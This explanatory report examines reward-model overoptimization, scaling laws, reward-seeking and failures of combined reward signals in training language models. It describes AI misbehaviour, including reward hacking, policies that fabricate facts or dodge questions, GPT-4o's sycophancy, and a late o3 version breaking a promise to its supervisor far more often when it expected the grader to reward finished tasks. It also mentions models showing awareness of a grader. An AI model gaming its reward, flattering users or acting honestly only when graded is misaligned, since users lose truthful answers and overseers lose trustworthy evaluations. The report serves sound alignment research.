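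Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-N, it comes at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, it comes at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gain of b × d. If a is 1 and b is 0.2 (invented values), best-of-N peaks at a distance of 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25. Since the divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, reaching the peak requires choosing among about 1,400 answers. The whole gain disappears at twice that distance, which would take about 200 billion answers. Best-of-N therefore tends to become computationally impractical before it erases the gain. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced.

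Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. They also varied the ingredients:

- Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same at every size while b fell smoothly, so the peak came later and higher.
- More data helped too, though not according to any clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Going over the same data four times changed nothing, while four times as much data helped substantially.
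- A larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers tried only two policy sizes.

Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true reward plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. For each point the score rises, the average true reward then rises by a fraction of a point equal to the true reward's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, the true reward rises half as much as the score on average. This kind of noise makes optimization less effective, but optimizing harder still doesn't lower the true reward on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers outside the range the reward model learned from.

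The experiment deliberately leaves out the second part of the error, the raters' own mistakes, which a real reward model also inherits. Gao and colleagues name this omission as their main limitation.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall in true quality also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimization and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from a written list of criteria. On a set of hard medical questions, true quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the training measure rose to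 72%.

True quality does not always fall under optimization, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model does no harm if it scores every answer too high by the same amount. The harm depends on whether the model's errors favor the same answers that optimization favors. True quality may rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

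The main revision concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on what any method can gain from M comparisons:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The proof simplifies the problem by treating rewards as independent draws from a bell curve, and it does not model language. In practice, the result implies that K should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3.

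The test used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M, which grows by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. The plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in some settings, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns from more data.

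Aouad and colleagues also studied overoptimization with label errors. They drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The same curve still fit, though slightly less closely, and they suspect that noisy labels need more data to show the pattern clearly. The errors fell mostly on close calls and favored no kind of answer, so the experiment did not test shared bias. They also reweighted or selected answers from a fixed pool instead of training a policy, so they did not test reinforcement learning, which can move a policy further from its starting point.

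### Why accuracy is a weak guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons it ranks correctly. The reward model in the invented example would get the best possible score on such a test, because the test would contain no strange answers.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) show that equally accurate reward models can produce policies that fail in different ways. They trained policies against two reward models of matched accuracy, neither of which checked facts. In 97% to 100% of tests, policies trained against the one that favored confident details made up facts about things that don't exist. Those trained against the other, which favored displays of diligence, avoided answering 67% to 98% of factual questions. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in score did not reflect any gain in true quality. In these runs the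 gold reward leveled off instead of falling.

Better tests of reward models help somewhat. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. Others, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow, have several right answers and test whether the reward model strongly prefers one of them to another. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

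The researchers then had 113 of the reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, and benchmark scores predicted the quality of the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. The scores were less predictive when the researchers used 17 of the models for reinforcement learning. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest scorers hardly helped, because their developers had built them from a different model than the policy or trained them on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself.

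Distance from the original policy probably explains part of the contrast. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a KL divergence of only 1.8, so the reward model mostly scores answers like those the policy already gave. The original RewardBench did worse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on it went with worse results after RLHF.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores two answers. A reward model that puts the better answer ahead by 0.02 is as accurate as one that puts it ahead by 2, but at a β of 1, optimizing the first multiplies the odds of the better answer by 1.02 and optimizing the second multiplies them by 7.4. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount is at least proportional to 1 / (reward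 variance)^(1/3), where reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over the answers that the policy actually gives. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, that minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

In their main experiment, the researchers treated one reward model as the truth and trained five others on its labels, varying the share of training answers that came from the policy itself. They also made a flattened version of the true reward, which shrank the gaps between scores but kept their order. The table shows the true reward, its flattened version and three of the five trained models, with all scores on a common scale.

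| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened reward was perfectly accurate, yet it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. One of the learned reward models beat the true reward in the first couple of passes through the data. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative sign of the second correlation means little, because there were so few reward models and one of them was flat by design. An average of accuracy and variance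 predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy still matters later in training. In long training runs against a learned reward model, the true reward stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise with the score. Variance affects how fast the policy changes, and accuracy affects whether those changes improve it. Both depend on the policy, so no leaderboard can identify a reward model that is best for every policy.

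### Learning the quality or learning the grader

The case for human feedback also assumes that rewarding a quality during training gives the system that quality. A policy could instead learn to predict what its grader will reward and produce that. As long as the grader rewards honesty, this policy behaves the same way as an honest one and earns the same reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish reward-seeking from trying to please users. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that both copies write code in the style the grader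 supposedly prefers. The documents must give the grader and users different preferences, because a model that only wanted to please users might otherwise assume that they share the grader's taste.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anything they read. The trend was clear on some tests and mixed on others.

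The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. After reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and leadership wants honesty, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. After reading that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants finished tasks, it did so 9% of the time. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

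This weakens the premise in a way that better labels can't fix. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) observe in a summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that even with a perfect grader, a reward-seeking model could go wrong wherever nobody is grading. It would also do well on safety tests for the wrong reason.

The evidence is limited because the grader in these documents was mainly an automatic code checker, not a reward model fitted to human preferences. The researchers also implanted the beliefs, and OpenAI never released these versions of o3. But similar signs have appeared in newer systems. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt and the model's written reasoning never mentioned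 grading.

### Stopping sooner, asking again, and trusting less

The usual protection against overoptimization is to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. In the invented example, a developer who stopped at a β of 3 would get nearly all the benefit and little of the harm. But Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked only as a form of early stopping. At any given distance, policies trained with a penalty had no more gold reward than policies trained without one. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty doesn't improve the reward, and the developer still has to find the peak by having people judge the policy's answers during training.

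Those judgments can also serve as new training data. At a β of 4, about 23% of the policy's answers in the example are strange, so about 41% of new comparisons would include at least one, and raters would quickly expose the error. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each:

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k).

The extra gain from k rounds is b × d × log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This is a prediction from their formula, not an experimental result, and it assumes a and b stay the same in every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining on fresh feedback slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each time. The first gains can be large, as the summarization experiment by Ziegler and colleagues showed.

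If checks are expensive, it may be better to make many with small penalties. Wang and colleagues trained policies that learned to fabricate or dodge, and penalized answers that failed an audit. For the same expected penalty, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. Auditing answers at random worked as well per audit as targeting suspicious ones. New labels and audits correct the reward model's errors, but not biases that the auditors share with the raters.

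The third approach is to trust a score less when it is uncertain. A developer can train several reward models and subtract a measure of their disagreement from the average score. Suppose five models score the strange answer at 4, 1, −2, 5 and −3. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 3.5, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves −2.5. A good answer with scores between 1.8 and 2.2 keeps nearly all its reward. The method fails if all five models make the same wrong guess, which is quite possible when they have learned from the same labels. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

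*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces rewards when a policy's own estimates of value disagree or when raters disagree. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial raters, which are very different from a chatbot. The method also assumes that errors are largest where uncertainty is largest. This assumption fails when raters share a bias, because they agree and the discount never applies. When raters honestly disagree, the discount steers the policy away from good answers that some people dislike.

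None of these methods addresses reward-seeking, because a policy that tracks what its grader rewards can adapt to a corrected reward as easily as to a faulty one. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for reward-seeking at intervals during training, before the model has learned to behave well whenever it expects to be graded.

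## Errors from combining and reusing reward signals

Developers usually train deployed chatbots on the total of several rewards, such as one for accuracy, one for safety and one for what users like. The total can favor bad answers even if each reward looks useful by itself. Developers also train new models on the outputs of old ones, so a new model can pick up errors caused by a faulty reward even after developers stop using that reward.

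### Weighted sums

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₖ × rₖ.

Each r is an answer's score on one signal, and each w is the weight the developer gives that signal.

In a hypothetical example, a user states a false belief, and the policy can correct it or agree. An accuracy signal scores the correction 1 point higher, and a signal from users' reactions scores agreement 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on reactions, the correction scores higher overall by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, agreement scores higher by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. Agreement scores higher whenever the weight on users' reactions exceeds one third. The table shows how often the policy would agree after training if it agreed 30% of the time before and training reached the ideal solution.

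| Optimization pressure β | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 76% |
| 30 | under 0.01% | 99% |

Both signals are the same in the two columns, so testing each one separately would not reveal the difference.

A signal's weight can be a poor guide to its influence on the total. Doubling every score on a signal has the same effect as doubling its weight, so a signal with a small weight may still strongly affect the total if its scores are widely spread. Signals that favor the same answers also reinforce each other in the total, as *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. Suppose the developer gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and adds two user signals, thumbs and return visits, with weights of 0.2 each. If both user signals favor agreement by 2, agreement again wins by 0.2.

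Changing a reward's weight may also have less effect than the developer expects. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on math problems with one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short is much easier to learn than solving the problems. The researchers kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. The share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard competition test, hardly changed at length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

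The training algorithm may be part of the reason. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy generates several answers to a prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average total reward from each answer's total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in a group is wrong, the totals differ only in the length reward, and the division cancels its weight, so a weight of 0.25 has the same effect as a weight of 1. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the weights also had little effect in the researchers' own algorithm, which normalizes each reward before weighting it.

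Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With the researchers' algorithm, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% under the plain sum to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The model scored 55.4% on AIME before training, so training with the plain sum made its answers shorter but slightly less accurate on that test. On the four other math tests, accuracy rose slightly even under the plain sum.

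*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) identifies a related weakness in weighted sums, which keep rewarding improvements in a quality that is already good enough. The paper proposes transforming each reward before adding it to the others, so that further gains on a high score count for less.

### Hearts as a training signal

Meta has measured the effects of adding users' reactions to other reward signals. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. Users do this for only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%.

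They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in the reward, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then compared the versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
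| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The answers became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. But the model also learned to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

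By the usual standard, the reward model was excellent. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in heart reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which were optimized for hearts. The researchers knew that it sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate. A fault in one reward signal stays harmless only while another signal is weighted heavily enough to offset it.

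Each reward in this experiment had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward did not directly score the answers that the heart reward scored. Han and colleagues suggest that a better method would reward hearts only in answers with a high helpfulness score. This method resembles the conditional length reward.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 and published its explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

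OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. The company often tests small training changes separately and then combines them into one update. The April update included changes to how user feedback was used, to ChatGPT's memory of a user, and to how recent the data was. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

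According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs signal probably made this worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Testing each change separately could miss the problem because the reward is a weighted sum. For example, if the correction leads agreement by 0.4 and two changes each reduce that lead by 0.3 (invented figures), either change alone leaves the correction 0.1 ahead, but both together put agreement 0.2 ahead.

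Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations and A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version, looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' impressions because users who had tried it liked it. The company later said this was "the wrong call".

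The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage, and the policy had just been trained on thumbs ratings. A policy that learns to earn approval will do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers have improved. Likewise, in Meta's experiment, the version that users gave the most hearts had the lowest helpfulness score.

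*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The update, known internally as HH, stood out among several candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to flatter users and prolong conversations. Three employees said this team had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the team may have discussed the problem without reporting it through the formal review.

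By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the update was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. The contractors on Project Lily have since worked on the same problem.

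An earlier and shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that users come to regret, but it would do less about flattery they keep enjoying or false beliefs they never discover.

OpenAI described its account of the causes as an "early assessment". It did not publish the weights, or retrain the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy went away. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff reached a similar conclusion internally, that they had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

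But the April changes can't explain all of the sycophancy. The late March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at math, science and coding than the one before. The *New York Times* investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in use for only a few days, but ChatGPT excessively validated some users through the spring and summer.

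### How the goblins spread

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces much of the habit to a reward for one style of conversation.

ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including a playful one called "Nerdy". OpenAI had used a separate reward to train its models in this style, and that reward tended to favor answers that mentioned creatures. In an audit of training data, the reward was higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference, which may have been small in many datasets.

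The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference but not the third of the mentions that came from responses without those instructions.

OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training, both with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although OpenAI had applied the reward only in the Nerdy one. A policy is a single network, so training that makes a phrase more likely in one setting can make it more likely elsewhere. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that then carries the habit into later models:

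1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin". The score belongs to the whole answer, so the word gets credit along with the playfulness.
3. The policy uses the word more often in the answers it produces during training.
4. Developers put some of these answers into the fine-tuning data that a model learns to imitate.
5. The model that imitates them uses the word even more readily, and its own answers can supply the next round.

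A small error can grow quickly in such a loop. In a made-up example, a word appears in 0.1% of answers and raises an answer's reward by 0.2. At an optimization pressure β of 10, training multiplies the odds of the word by e², or 7.4, so it now appears in 0.7% of answers. If the next model imitates those answers exactly and trains with the same reward, the share rises to 5.2%, and one more round brings it to 29%. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't prevent this, because each new round measures it from a policy that already uses the word more often. Three rounds at a β of 10 have the same effect as one round at a β of 30.

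Removing the reward after the second round would keep it from strengthening the habit further, but the next model would still learn from data in which 5.2% of answers contain the word. OpenAI therefore needed to correct both the reward and the data. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered training data that contained creature words.

These corrections came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The investigators found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become habits too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed its coding tool, Codex, not to mention these creatures unless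 doing so is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

The case is good evidence that a reward error can spread beyond the setting where a developer applies the reward. It doesn't show that human feedback was at fault, because OpenAI never says why the Nerdy reward favored goblins. The reward may have come from people's ratings, an AI judge or something else. OpenAI also did not measure how much of the spread came from reused answers and how much from training a single network on several styles. During training, the words also became more common in answers produced without the Nerdy instructions, which suggests that sharing one network contributed. Their presence in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data suggests that reused answers did too.

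Filtering the data may not remove a judge's biases. Kim and Choi passed on a judge's preference for an animal through its scores for lists of numbers, which contained no animal names to filter out. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favorite animals, which is a reason to correct the reward as well as the data. However, a typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by only about 7%.

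### A reward with the wrong sign

Combining rewards and penalties can also lead to programming errors. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI explains that this would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty that keeps the policy close to natural language.

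The likely explanation is that the penalty was part of the total that the first reversal affected. A single reversal would then have rewarded the policy for moving away from natural language. Reversing the penalty a second time restored it, so the algorithm maximized

−(average reward) − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀).

The optimal policy for this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(−β × reward), so it favors fluent text that people would hate. With the earlier examples' reward gap of 2 and a β of 1, a better answer that starts at 10% falls to 1.5% instead of rising to 45.1%.

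The raters were instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the reward model learned this correctly. Because the sign of the reward was reversed, the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text. The training labels did not cause the failure, and better ones would not have prevented it, because a more accurate reward model would only have identified the worst possible text more reliably.

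The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They later suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, just as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the assembly line. This makes sense when raters judge the policy's latest answers during training, since they may see a fault before the developers do.

### How people found the faults

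In all four cases, people noticed something odd in the answers, while the numbers that developers were watching looked normal or even improved.

| Fault | First sign | What the usual measures showed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's goodbyes | Researchers read the model's answers | Heart reactions rose; the helpfulness score fell |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Expert testers felt that something was off; users complained after the launch | Evaluations and A/B tests looked good |
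| Goblins | Users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar; a researcher had noticed the creatures | No evaluation or training metric pointed to a cause |
| Reversed sign | Researchers saw the finished model | Nobody was watching |

The most extreme fault was the easiest to recognize, because anyone who read a few of the explicit continuations would have known that something was wrong. A single mention of a goblin looked harmless, so that habit became obvious only when people counted the word across many conversations. When OpenAI first did this in November, it found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, but the increase did not seem alarming. After GPT-5.4 came out, mentions of the creatures became even more common, and investigators linked them to the Nerdy personality. Codex then compared training outputs that contained the words with outputs from the same task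 that did not, and one reward stood out immediately.

Developers could make a similar comparison before training by writing pairs of answers that differ in a known way, such as a correction and a flattering agreement. They would score both answers with each signal and with the weighted total. A reversed sign would be easy to spot because the total would rank obviously bad answers first. For GPT-4o, running this test before any user saw the model could have shown whether the new total favored agreement.

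This check finds only the faults that somebody thinks to look for, and nobody would have written a test for goblins. To find unexpected faults, developers can compare the answers of successive models and look for any word or habit that has become much more common. They have to do this before the answers become training data for the next model.

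## Training with fewer human judgments

Developers now get much of their training signal from sources other than people's comparisons. An AI model can compare answers using written principles or grade them against a list of criteria, and a program can check some answers. These methods are the strongest objection to the claim that trustworthy AI depends on human feedback. If developers can describe a quality in writing or check for it, the first premise of the argument fails for that quality, and raters' faults may stop mattering.

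People still write the principles, criteria and reference answers, and a mistake in one of these can affect far more of the training than a mistake in a single label.

### Written principles and AI comparisons

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels of harm. They wrote 16 principles and called the list a constitution. One principle told the AI judge to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The training had five steps:

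1. People wrote 42,496 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and a language model wrote 140,335 more.
2. A chatbot answered each prompt, criticized its answer according to a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. It did this four times per prompt.
3. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge estimated how likely each was to be the better one under a randomly drawn principle.
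5. The researchers fitted a reward model to these 182,831 AI comparisons and to 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They then trained the policy against it in the usual way.

People therefore still made 43% of the comparisons. The chatbot in the second step had learned from human feedback on helpfulness, so raters' preferences influenced the rewritten answers too.

Anthropic wanted to fix a fault in its earlier chatbot, which was trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness and often gave canned refusals to sensitive questions. Crowd workers had rewarded these evasive answers, probably because the researchers had simply asked them to pick the more harmless answer. The new model was almost never evasive, and crowd workers judged it more harmless than the models trained on human labels alone.

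That comparison was not quite fair, though. For the new tests, the researchers told workers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that engaged with the question. The rival model had been trained on labels collected under the old instructions, and Bai and colleagues think the change lowered its score. New human labels under the new instructions might also have fixed the evasiveness, but AI feedback clearly saved the cost of collecting them.

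When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A probability of 60% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, while 99% corresponds to 4.6. The limit reduces the damage from an overconfident judge, but it also means that the reward model learns the same small gap from a direct comparison whether the worse answer is slightly rude or extremely harmful.

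Policies trained for too long were also overoptimized, becoming harsh toward users or adding boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

An AI judge eliminates some kinds of corruption, such as raters clicking at random to finish early or picking the worse answer out of spite, but its biases affect every label it produces. When only some raters secretly use a chatbot, the honest raters' labels limit the effect of the chatbot's biases. If the chatbot supplies all the labels and always favors the more confident answer, the learned gap grows without limit unless the developer caps the probabilities.

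Liu, Shi and Sun describe the method as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI model does. The method works better the more closely these probabilities match. They report that AI feedback has performed as well as human feedback on some summarization and dialogue tasks at much lower cost, but that many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor.

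### What Anthropic and OpenAI use now

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic explains that it has replaced a list of separate principles with a long document that gives reasons for the behavior it wants. Claude uses this document to produce training data, including conversations where the constitution might apply, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. The same passage can therefore influence both the answers a new model imitates and the comparisons that shape its reward.

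A small group wrote the text. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and "many other contributors". Outside experts commented on drafts. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the result as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules. Anthropic prefers broad standards because they cope better with unforeseen cases, but they also leave more to the model's judgment. If the standard is to balance honesty with compassion, for example, Claude decides where the balance lies each time it ranks two answers.

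Anthropic also still uses human raters in training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, mentions paid workers who do "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It doesn't give their share of the preference labels, so outsiders can't tell how much of the ranking people do.

The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Since only differences between rewards count, an equal bonus for two Claude answers cancels out. The leniency would matter if the judge compared Claude's answer with one from a person or another company's model.

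OpenAI also still combines human ratings with other reward signals, but its account of the GPT-4o update did not give their weights.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually with a weight for each. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total is the reward. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer tells the patient when to seek emergency care. Developers use rubrics in fields such as medical advice and scientific writing, where no program can check the whole answer.

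Separate criteria make it easier to see why an answer scored well, and they keep a rater's general liking for long or flattering answers from directly affecting the total. But somebody has to choose the criteria and weights, and a quality that nobody lists doesn't count toward the score. The judge can also misapply a sound criterion.

In July 2026, Leung, Lumer and colleagues measured how often that happens (*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*). They used a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, with 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. They planted errors in about 60% of the claims. For each pair, a judge had to decide whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim, for a total of 1,248 decisions. One claim, for example, called a Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant but contradicts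 the claim, because a Taylor series is an infinite sum.

To produce the reference labels, six AI judges each made every decision, and a human reviewed them all. The judges were unanimous on 870 decisions and disagreed on 378, which the human settled. On the disputed decisions, individual judges agreed with the human 38% to 85% of the time on relevance and 43% to 67% on factual support, so none could have reliably replaced the human.

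Leung and colleagues suggest combining judges to reduce noise, and a vote might have done better than a single judge, but their figures leave room for doubt because the majority may often have been wrong too. In 44% of the disputed cases only one judge dissented, and in 12% the judges split evenly, so most of the rest were probably four against two. If the human had always sided with the majority, the average judge would have matched the human about 72% of the time, but on factual support even the best judge reached only 67%. This inference is rough because the pattern of splits may have differed between the two questions and some judges gave half marks.

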